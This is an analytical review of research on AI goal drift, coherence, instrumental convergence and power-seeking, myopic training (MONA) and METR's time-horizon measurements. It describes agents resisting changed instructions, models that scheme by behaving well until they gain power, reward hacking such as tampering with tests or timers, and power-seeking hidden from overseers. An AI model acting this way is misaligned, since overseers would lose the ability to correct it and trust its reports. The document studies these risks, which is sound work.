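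The drift score measures how far the share of its budget that an agent put into suitable stocks fell below the share it put there when left undisturbed. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2. The maximum score is 1, and each result is an average over 20 runs.

When the instructions merely stated the goal of making profits, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. With emissions as the goal, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agent that the stated goal was its only goal reduced drift significantly in every case. Oddly, the more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the plainly stated profit goal, scoring above 0.9, while the two smaller models scored between 0.5 and 0.6. The messages caused the most drift when they appealed to the models' training to be helpful, honest and harmless. So an agent with a high score may have responded to what seemed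 like good reasons rather than lost track of its goal. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that there is no agreed criterion for goal drift and that telling drift from acceptable adaptation remains difficult.

In a harder version, the agents were told to make money first, as a means, and then return to cutting emissions. This is closer to the worry about power-seeking because it tests whether an agent starts to treat a means as an end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no misaligned purchases in 240 runs, even after 64 steps of profit-seeking that filled more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the original goal after 16 steps. Agents were generally worse at selling stocks that no longer fitted the goal than at buying ones that did.

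Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. Replacing the money-making phase with meaningless filler of the same length caused much less drift, so distance from the instructions was probably not the main cause. When they filled the record with examples of the agent replying in nonsense, drift rose with the number of examples. They concluded that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant. If they are right, an agent that keeps chasing money after it should have stopped may just be repeating what it did before, with no attachment to money.

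*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over 30 steps of pressure, every model except the old GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift. But when newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had already drifted, several drifted too. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further after taking over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift in the stock-trading tests.

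In another of their experiments, which comes close to the test Christiano proposed, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote its original instructions to ask for lower emissions and let it run for 10 more. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched. For most of these models, then, a person could choose a new target by changing the prompt. The failures to switch don't show that a model had profit as a goal, because a model that was only copying its own earlier behaviour would also have kept pursuing it.

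Menon and colleagues are uneasy about their encouraging results. They write that agents' inability to pursue goals steadily over long contexts currently limits the risk from deception, and that agents that resist drift may also resist correction. This is the trade-off Soares describes. Their evidence is limited. They ran each stock-trading experiment ten times and a second simulation, set in an emergency room, five times. The results of the second simulation suggested that inherited drift depends heavily on the setting. Both studies gave models all their goals through prompts, so neither tested goals acquired in training, which are the ones Carlsmith worries about.

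Other work supports a link between persistence and skill without explaining it. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* introduced small tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on a simple adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software repair jobs. But models that are better at one thing tend to be better at most things, so Christiano's account of general competence would also predict this high correlation. Persistence also remains imperfect at a basic level. *Push Your Agent* (2026) tested whether agents keep working until they have actually completed a stated number of items, and even strong commercial agents had trouble when the number was high.

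Observing an agent's behaviour may never be enough to establish its goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also examines a language model's internal activity as it navigates a grid towards a goal square. From this activity, the researchers decoded a rough map of the model's position and the goal's location, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves broadly fitted what they decoded. This is a promising way to study planning horizons, but success on a grid doesn't show that the method could detect a model's plans for the next year.

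### Scattered and systematic failures

Soares assumes that a more capable system will pursue its goals more consistently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed instead that coherence tends to fall as intelligence rises. He observed that humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, are a "hot mess" of shifting objectives and self-defeating behaviour. If the same pattern holds for AI systems, the danger comes more from accidents than from the single-minded pursuit of a wrong goal.

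Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this in work connected with the AI developer Anthropic. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the authors. They gave a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into bias, the part that is the same each time, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

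Incoherence is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose mistakes show no consistent direction. The tests included science and general knowledge questions, software repair, and questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family.

Across these tests, models became more incoherent as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain this, since harder questions take longer and models may guess more on them. To check, the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but much more incoherent.

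Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones, although that last trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggested that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

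Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI will probably fail in inconsistent ways that don't serve any stable goal. Their measure of incoherence doesn't fully support this, because it is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose one model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a better model has 0.05 for each. The better model makes a quarter of the error, and both kinds of error have fallen, yet its incoherence has doubled from 25 to 50 per cent. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM complains that readers will take "incoherent" in its everyday sense, which differs from the technical definition. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the measure lumps together failures with different causes and remedies.

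The 2023 theory had drawn a similar complaint. In the replies to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a commenter pointed out that under its idea of coherence, a thermostat is extremely coherent because it always reacts the same way. Another denied that most work on AI risk assumes machines more coherent than people, and was planning for AI about as incoherent as people are.

The experiments also do little to weaken Soares's argument, because they examine failures and he was writing about what success requires. Hägele and colleagues say that variance usually builds up over a long run unless something corrects it. When they averaged the answers from several attempts, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts. An agent in the world often can't average over attempts because it can't undo its actions, but noticing a mistake and returning to the target is another form of correction.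 If Soares is right, developers who want agents to finish long jobs will have to give them this ability.

The experiments could not have detected a scheming model either. They require questions with known right answers, and a model that scores well in order to gain power later would try to answer correctly. The researchers also chose tasks where they thought the training objective was sound, and they warn that consistent errors could come to dominate if developers train capable models on badly specified objectives. Their result is decent evidence that the models of 2025 often fail at hard problems by being erratic, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable model would do when it succeeds.

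### Scoring the predictions of 2023

Soares gave no date and no test, which annoyed several people who replied to him. Later evidence still fits his first claim fairly well. Models have become much better at long tasks since 2023, and in the stock-trading simulation the newer ones also keep to a goal under pressure that still makes GPT-4o mini stray from it. This research has not tested his second claim, that the goal will differ from the intended one, because the experimenters supplied the goals themselves.

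Christiano's view that a different prompt gives you a different target has held up for most, but not all, of the models that Menon and colleagues tried. But the conditions behind it are changing. Developers now widely train agents with reinforcement learning, which the commenter on Christiano's side had said would undermine his own reassurance. They also train models directly to reason at length and act through tools, which counts against the prediction that agency would come mostly from scaffolds.

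The deadline for the prediction about novels has passed. The first part would be easy to score with a blind comparison against novels from a bookshop. The condition that the AI be as tool-like as GPT-4 is much harder to score because nobody agreed how to measure it, and one participant said this was almost the entire disagreement. The sceptic had suggested polling researchers on how much a system seems to want things. A poll would have produced a number, but it might not have persuaded anyone, because researchers already disagree about what wanting is.

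Sohl-Dickstein's own later work gives mixed support for his theory, since larger models were sometimes less coherent and sometimes more. Carlsmith's 25 per cent estimate can't be tested yet. It applies to a somewhat better-than-human model with coherent goals, and even if a developer trained one, its good behaviour in tests wouldn't show whether the outcome he gave a 25 per cent chance had occurred.

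## The case that long horizons alone would not make AI seek power

Several philosophers think a long planning horizon is a weaker reason to expect an AI to seek power than the arguments so far suggest. An agent could plan decades ahead and know that power would help it, and still have no inclination to take any. If so, we learn little about the danger by tracking how horizons grow, and it would be more useful to ask what agents want and how much people let them do.

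### What the argument has to prove

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to run together:

- *Goal Realization*: certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

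In defining instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers the second claim from the first. Thorstad thinks the argument for catastrophe needs the third, which is much stronger. Most people pursue money to some extent, but very few try to rule the world, partly because they would probably fail and partly because most of them find the idea unappealing.

A longer planning horizon supports Goal Realization, because power is more likely to be worth the effort of getting it when an agent has longer to use it. It doesn't establish the other two claims. The ruthless agent in the earlier illustration sought power once enough steps remained, but only because it was assumed to care about nothing except its reward.

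People often defend the third claim by arguing that developers will soon deploy misaligned agents, with goals nobody wanted, and that such agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad replies that by the usual definitions, even a system that valued green tea slightly too highly would count as misaligned. The argument requires extreme misalignment, in which the agent gives far too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity or values something else so much that getting it outweighs that harm.

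Many agents have learned the wrong goal. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to open chests with keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts these examples but points out that many involve very simple systems, and that a language model understands what people mean much better. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, because this would cause needless harm.

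This exchange is the weakest evidence in Thorstad's paper. He concedes that GPT-4o is far from the best model, and its reply shows only that it can give the right answer in a conversation. A model that was behaving well to gain power later would give the same answer. But Thorstad's argument doesn't depend much on the exchange, because he claims that nobody has shown that misalignment will be extreme. The examples of simple agents with buckets and keys don't show it either.

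### Whether the theorems fill the gap

Turner and colleagues proved that if one shuffles an agent's rewards among the available states in every possible way, most shuffled versions favour keeping options open. Thorstad doubts that this result, or their related result about avoiding shutdown, supports the third claim.

An agent that avoids shutdown is not necessarily trying to disempower anyone. If it already had a catastrophic goal, its resistance would matter a great deal, because people could not stop it by switching it off. But avoiding shutdown doesn't show that it would have such a goal. The theorems define power as being well placed to achieve one's goals, so even an agent with a harmless goal, such as saving whales, would want power in this sense.

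Thorstad also describes a way to exploit the counting in the theorems, using an imagined place he calls Dreamland, where an agent harmlessly counts sheep and can never leave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent can end up switched off or in any of nine other states, and it values all ten differently. If we shuffle the values at random, being switched off is best one time in ten. If we then replace the "off" state with 91 connected Dreamland states, there are 100 states in total, and the best one is in Dreamland 91 times in 100. So if the counting argument is sound, we could make most agents safe by offering them Dreamland. But the number of states is a poor guide to a clever agent's behaviour if the agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another.

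His best objection is that counting the ways to shuffle an agent's values doesn't show which values it is likely to have. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If blackmailing and murdering her are added, at −150 and −500, three quarters of the ways of shuffling these values would make him a criminal. He doesn't conclude that he was lucky to turn out law-abiding, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random, and adding crimes to the list doesn't make him more likely to have committed one.

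Training also makes some goals much more likely than others, but this objection leaves open which ones. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith argued that many different goals could lead a model to score well once it understands its situation. Where training doesn't favor one goal over another, the number of goals of each kind might matter again.

### What an agent with random desires would do

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad rejects. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and works out which choices it would probably make.

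Each way the world could turn out gets a randomly drawn number for how well it satisfies Sia. Every outcome has the same expected number, each number is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it, and knowing one number tells us nothing about the others. So in any single choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to seize the world's computers.

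With more options, some biases appear, and Sia becomes more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act that is certain to lead to one outcome has the value of a single random draw. An act that could lead to any of four equally likely outcomes has the average value of four draws, which varies only half as much. The certain act is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. If the desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's value is proportional to √(Σp²), where the p's are the probabilities of its possible outcomes.

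This bias is modest. In Gallow's example with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He sees no reason to think that gathering resources or improving one's own mind generally leaves less to chance. If anything, an agent that makes itself cleverer will be less able to predict what it will do next.

Sia also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and later choose between two prizes, or change them and certainly get the first prize. Keeping them gives it the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives it a third, in which it gets the first prize but has different desires. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times in three. Even this bias is controversial. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require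 an agent to preserve its goals.

The last bias does depend on length. Sia might play a game in which, each day, it can take that day's prize and end the game or wait for the next day's prize. With two prizes, it is equally likely to take the first or wait. With ten, nine of the ten possible plans begin by waiting, so it waits on the first day 90 per cent of the time. With a hundred, that rises to 99 per cent. A longer future therefore gives an agent with random desires more reason to keep its options open.

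Gallow denies that this amounts to wanting to survive. Suppose Sia can choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it gets the same choice again. Many plans start with roulette and only one starts with the safe option, so an agent that settles on a whole plan at the start will probably pull the trigger. He also points out that an agent can be more likely to do one thing than another without being likely to do either. If you ask people for a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but unlikely to say either.

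Gallow's conclusions depend on the assumption that Sia could care about anything, including how it reaches an outcome. For example, Sia might want to calculate digits of pi but dislike interrupting the calculation to take over more hardware. The assumption is reasonable if we know nothing about Sia's desires. But the agents people worry about most may care mainly about results, and the mathematics is less reassuring about them.

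### When power is worth having

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines agents that care only about final outcomes. He was replying to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, which appeared as *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. For example, a person who can only toss a coin to decide between two outcomes has less power than one who can also choose either outcome directly.

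An agent with random preferences is more likely to choose a position that offers everything another does and something more, but the additions may be of no use to it. If the position extends the range of possible outcomes in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get there. Tarsney thinks money, energy and computing capacity come close to this, because they help with nearly any goal. Survival usually fits too, because a destroyed agent can have no further effect, while a surviving agent could get roughly the same result by doing nothing.

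Real choices rarely look like this, because most open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. With ten possible outcomes, his proof compares two positions. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves each of the others with a 1 in 9 chance. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3 in 12, and each of the others has a 1 in 12 chance.

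An agent that is happy with nine of the outcomes and dreads the tenth will prefer the first position, where it can prevent the tenth. An agent that wants only one of the ten will prefer the second position, which gives it a 25 per cent chance of getting that outcome instead of 11 per cent. We can't say which position offers more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, unless we know what the agent wants.

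The difficulty disappears when an agent can get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any set of preferences, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects most such agents to be tempted if they have a good chance of getting it, unless they already expect very good results without it or would lose a great deal by trying. In a world like ours, with many rivals and no realistic prospect of total control, he thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence.

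This defence has limits. Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and he allows that an agent could be averse to power itself. He also notes that people don't always have to compete for power. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever the others suggest, each has absolute power over the toppings. But he adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

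His conditions concern how much power an agent could gain and what the agent would have to give up or risk to get it. An agent that plans only a week ahead might meet them if one day were enough to gain control of everything that matters to it, while an agent that plans thirty years ahead might not if strong rivals would punish any attempt. A longer horizon helps an agent meet them only to the extent that it lets the agent gain more power or gives it more time to use that power.

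### Power that people have to grant

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that an AI system will be able to gain nearly absolute power. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes capability from power, which it defines as the ability to modify one's environment. A system can be extremely capable and have almost no power if nobody connects it to anything important. They use this distinction to argue that superintelligent AI would not make human labour superfluous (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of human work to be supervising AI.

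Narayanan and Kapoor think people will grant AI systems access in stages. Long before anyone trusts a system with important decisions, it will have to show that it is reliable in less important ones, and a system that takes instructions too literally or lacks common sense will fail. Their example of how slowly this goes is self-driving cars. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to progress because safety limited how quickly developers could extend each round of testing on real roads. They also reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or setting insurance premiums, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

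In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the authors write that they were offering an alternative to treating AI as exceptional, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They don't mean that AI will be unimportant.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Hospitals were slow to buy software that predicts sepsis, but in one study 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year, and in a survey of government employees, 51 per cent used AI daily or several times a week. The paper also cites a chatbot built into a major website that called itself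 "MechaHitler" after an untested update. The company took it down briefly, then restored it.

These figures, all from 2025 or earlier, show that people adopt AI quickly, but they are weaker evidence that people give it power. A doctor who pastes a treatment plan into a chat window hasn't given the model permission to prescribe. The figures on programming are more worrying, because an agent that writes and runs code needs access to the computers that run it. AI Futures Project cites a claim by Microsoft's chief executive that AI already wrote 30 per cent of the company's code.

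Granting access in stages would also do little to stop a system that behaved well until it had enough access, because it would pass every early test. And an agent that can break into computers can get access without anyone granting it. Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to say that intelligence is not the same as power, but the distinction protects people only while they control which systems get access.

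### Long projects with short aims

If the danger comes from agents that aim at distant outcomes, people could try to complete long projects without them. The simplest way is to divide the work. To replace a company's payroll system, a manager could ask one agent to describe how the old system works, another to write the part that calculates tax, and a third to look for errors. Each agent finishes when it delivers its piece, so none needs an aim that lasts longer than a day, even if the whole project takes a year.

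The researcher Eric Drexler has proposed a more general version called Comprehensive AI Services, in which many specialised systems provide services on request. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* takes his proposal to show that advanced AI need not be agentic or seek power by default, but adds that there may still be pressures towards agents. Christiano's reply to Soares, that a system can be good at reaching a target without having one of its own, also suggests that these specialised systems could be very capable.

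Somebody still has to decide how to divide the work, notice when the pieces don't fit together, and change the plan. The long-term aim belongs to the person who does this, but if the company also gives this job to an AI system, that system may again have the long-term aim. Work is also harder to divide when each step depends on what happened in the previous one, which is what makes a task long in METR's sense.

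Another way is to let one agent do the whole project but train it so that distant results never directly affect its reward. Lindner described this method on AXRP. Google DeepMind's *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", sets it out in full.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows from it. If r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ for the next, and γ is the discount factor, training pushes the agent to maximise:

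r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA replaces this with a score for the current step alone:

rᴵ + rᴬ

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to prepare for later work, because the overseer approves of good preparation. But it gets no extra reward if that preparation helps in a way the overseer didn't foresee.

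Suppose an agent designs a program on Monday and gets its only immediate reward on Tuesday, if the program passes a test. It can also tamper with the test on Monday. With invented numbers, its options might look like this:

| What the agent does on Monday | Overseer's approval on Monday | Average reward on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a familiar design | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Uses a better but unfamiliar design | 0.3 | 0.9 |
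| Tampers with the test | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Ordinary training credits Monday's action with Tuesday's reward, so the agent learns to tamper with the test. Under MONA, it learns to use the familiar design, because that gets the highest score on Monday. This works even if the overseer doesn't know that tampering would succeed, as long as the overseer sees no good reason for it and so doesn't approve.

The table also shows a drawback of this approach. The unfamiliar design was honest and would have earned 0.9, but the overseer didn't recognise its value, so the agent gets only 0.6. An agent trained this way has no incentive to learn strategies that its overseer can't understand, even harmless and very good ones. The better the overseer judges each step, the smaller this loss should be. Developers can choose how much of an agent's foresight comes from optimisation and how much from approval. Letting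 the agent optimise over longer stretches may help it discover more of the good designs, but also gives it more opportunities to tamper.

The method removes a reason for the agent to learn multi-step plots, which *MONA* treats as harder to address than cheating within a single step. It would not necessarily remove a long-term aim that the agent had acquired in another way, such as through earlier ordinary training.

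### What competition would reward

The best reply to these arguments is that developers may not choose the safer methods. Suppose two companies sell agents that run online shops. One trains its agents on an overseer's approval of each decision, and the other trains them on the shop's profit at the end of the year. If the second company's agents find profitable strategies that no overseer would have thought of, customers will see the higher profits and buy those agents, but they may not see how the agents earned the money. If companies have to match the most aggressive adopters to compete, the first company will have to change its methods or lose business.

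Training on final outcomes also makes Thorstad's point about lotteries less reassuring. He is right that training doesn't pick goals at random, but if control over suppliers, accounts and information raises a shop's profits, training on profits will favour agents that seek such control. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that if people punish this behaviour whenever they notice it, a model could learn to seek power discreetly, or where nobody is watching closely.

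This pressure would depend on how much better the outcome-trained agents are. If a good overseer recognises most useful strategies, the safer agents will earn nearly as much, and a shop owner who has to pay for the damage when an agent cheats may prefer them. The pressure is greatest in work where people can easily measure the final result but can't judge the steps, which includes much of the long-term work that companies would most like to hand over.

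## How long a task present models can complete

By November 2026, the best public models could finish tasks that would take a skilled person about a working week. This figure comes from an update that METR published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats an account of the update by the technology news site The Information. The Information counts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among these models and reports that the length of task leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

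The week is presumably a 50 per cent time horizon, METR's usual headline figure, so the models would fail at about half of such tasks. It is the time a human would need for the work, and an agent may need far less. How much we can infer about long projects depends on how METR gets its numbers.

### From human times to a curve

METR first measures how long people take to complete its tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Nguyen and Fithian, two Berkeley statisticians who re-analysed METR's data, report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that a typical task has about four human attempts.

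METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29 per cent of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 of its test suite, METR had too few valid human times and used an expert's figure instead.

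The agents attempt the same tasks several times each, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time for a task and p is the model's chance of completing it. The number α is higher for abler models, and β says how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The left-hand side is 0 when p is 50 per cent, so the 50 per cent horizon is the length at which the right-hand side is also 0:

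50% time horizon = 2^(α/β)

For the 80 per cent horizon, the right-hand side has to equal ln 4, or about 1.39.

For example, a model might have a 50 per cent horizon of two hours and a β of 0.7 (both numbers are invented). According to the curve, it would have a 67 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task, 33 per cent for a four-hour task and 20 per cent for an eight-hour task. Its 80 per cent horizon would be only about 30 minutes.

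METR also gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other. Each task in a family of n similar tasks has a weight of 1/√n, so nine variations on one problem together count as much as three unrelated problems.

The formula does not include how long an agent runs or when a model was released. The well-known upward trend appears only when METR plots the calculated horizons against the models' release dates.

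At its 50 per cent horizon, a model tends to succeed consistently at some tasks and fail consistently at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had an estimated horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 models. In 83 per cent of cases, all of a model's attempts at a given task ended the same way, whereas a simple version of METR's curve predicts about 60 per cent.

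A model with a two-hour horizon may fail at most ten-hour tasks and still do a few of them reliably, and we can't tell from the horizon which ones. This weakens the argument that a model is safe because it can't do long tasks.

### The values so far

METR published new estimates in January 2026 with version 1.1 of the suite. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that limits extreme estimates when fitting a curve. Before the correction, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, was 14.5 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the estimate was 12 hours by April, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

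| Model | Year of release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | before |
| o3 | 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | before |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | before |
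| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | after |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | roughly 16 hours, at the limit of the suite | too uncertain to rely on | after |

The last two rows are much less certain than the others because METR was running out of hard tasks. To find where a curve crosses 50 per cent, it needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little evidence of where the model's ability ends. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier, and Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether this apparent acceleration was real.

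METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on 8 May, together with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, described a weekend of excitement on social media over the result. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the excitement was misplaced. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he pointed out that the suite was too easy only for measuring the model's 50 per cent horizon, and that the same tasks would still be hard enough to measure an 80 or 95 per cent horizon.

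The estimates also depend on which tasks METR includes. For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 per cent and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and calls this a natural result of changing the suite without rigid criteria for selecting tasks.

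The software around the model also made some difference. METR moved its tests to a different system at the same time, and compared five models on the old tasks under both systems. The estimate for o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, and the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. These shifts are well within the confidence intervals, though o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly worse on the new system.

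METR's estimates of the speed of progress vary for similar reasons:

| Period and test suite | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original suite | 196 days | about 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, original suite | 165 days | about 4.6 times |
| Since 2023, version 1.1 | 131 days | about 7 times |
| Since 2024, version 1.1 | 89 days | about 17 times |
| November 2026 update, as reported in the press | 3.6 months | about 10 times |

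No single comparison with the 3.6-month doubling time in the last row shows a change of pace, because the periods and tasks differ in each case. Progress looks much faster than in the chart METR published in March 2025, which showed a doubling about every seven months, and slightly slower than the January 2026 figure of 89 days. It looks steady if the original chart showed a doubling every four months, as Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) both say, although METR's March 2025 chart doesn't match that figure. All of these figures describe exponential growth fast enough to make a horizon measured a year ago a poor guide to present models.

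### When an agent cheats

METR's method assumes that an agent that passes a test has done the task, but agents sometimes pass without doing it. An agent asked to make a program run faster, for example, might alter the timer so that it always reports a short run. This is called reward hacking, and it directly affects the horizon.

METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and its staff look for more by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score. METR has also rewritten or removed tasks that were too easy to cheat at.

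Reviewers who catch every case of cheating still have to decide how to count it. In an invented example, a model attempting tasks of 16 human hours succeeds honestly in 40 per cent of its runs, cheats in 30 per cent and fails in 30 per cent. The table shows the horizon each way of counting would give, for a curve that passes through this one point. β again measures how quickly success falls off with length.

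| Treatment of the runs with cheating | Success rate at 16 hours | Horizon if β is 0.7 | Horizon if β is 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% | 11 hours | 7 hours |
| Leave them out | 57% | 21 hours | 28 hours |
| Count them as successes | 70% | 37 hours | 86 hours |

The choice of success rate matters more when the curve is flatter, because a small change in the rate then moves the crossing point a long way. With a β of 0.35, the highest estimate is twelve times the lowest, even though the model's behavior is the same in each case.

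All three ways of counting a run in which the agent cheated can skew the estimate. Counting it as a failure may understate the agent's ability, because the agent might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving it out is fair only if agents cheat about as often on tasks they could do as on tasks they couldn't, and they might cheat more when they are stuck. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. The lowest figure is probably best for judging whether a company can rely on the model for a week's programming. No single figure is enough for judging the risk of power-seeking, because it also matters that an agent got round the rules.

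### Doubts about the human times

The accuracy of the horizon depends on the accuracy of the human times used to calculate it. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that these times are too unreliable to support the conclusions people draw from the chart. He focuses on the original suite of 170 tasks, especially the 97 from a collection called HCAST, because those include nearly all the tasks that take a person between a minute and five hours.

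METR had 286 successful human attempts at these 97 tasks, about three per task. It recruited the people mainly through its staff's professional contacts. Witkin calls it extremely unscientific to generalise from so few people in one social circle to all software engineers, let alone all humans.

Witkin also objects to how METR paid the workers. They got $50 to $100 an hour, so a slow worker earned more. Those who succeeded also got a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time for the task, and the full rate times the average time if they were also the fastest. On a task that averages four hours, a worker on $100 an hour who takes an extra hour earns another $100 but risks losing a $400 bonus. Going slowly therefore pays only if it lowers the worker's chance of being fastest by less than 25 percentage points. Workers with a good chance of being fastest have a reason to hurry, while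 those who expect to lose anyway have a reason to go slowly, so Witkin's objection has some force, but less than the hourly rate alone suggests.

METR concedes part of this in its general account of the method, though not in reply to Witkin. It says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need, because the people it hires lack the background that professionals have in their own jobs. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

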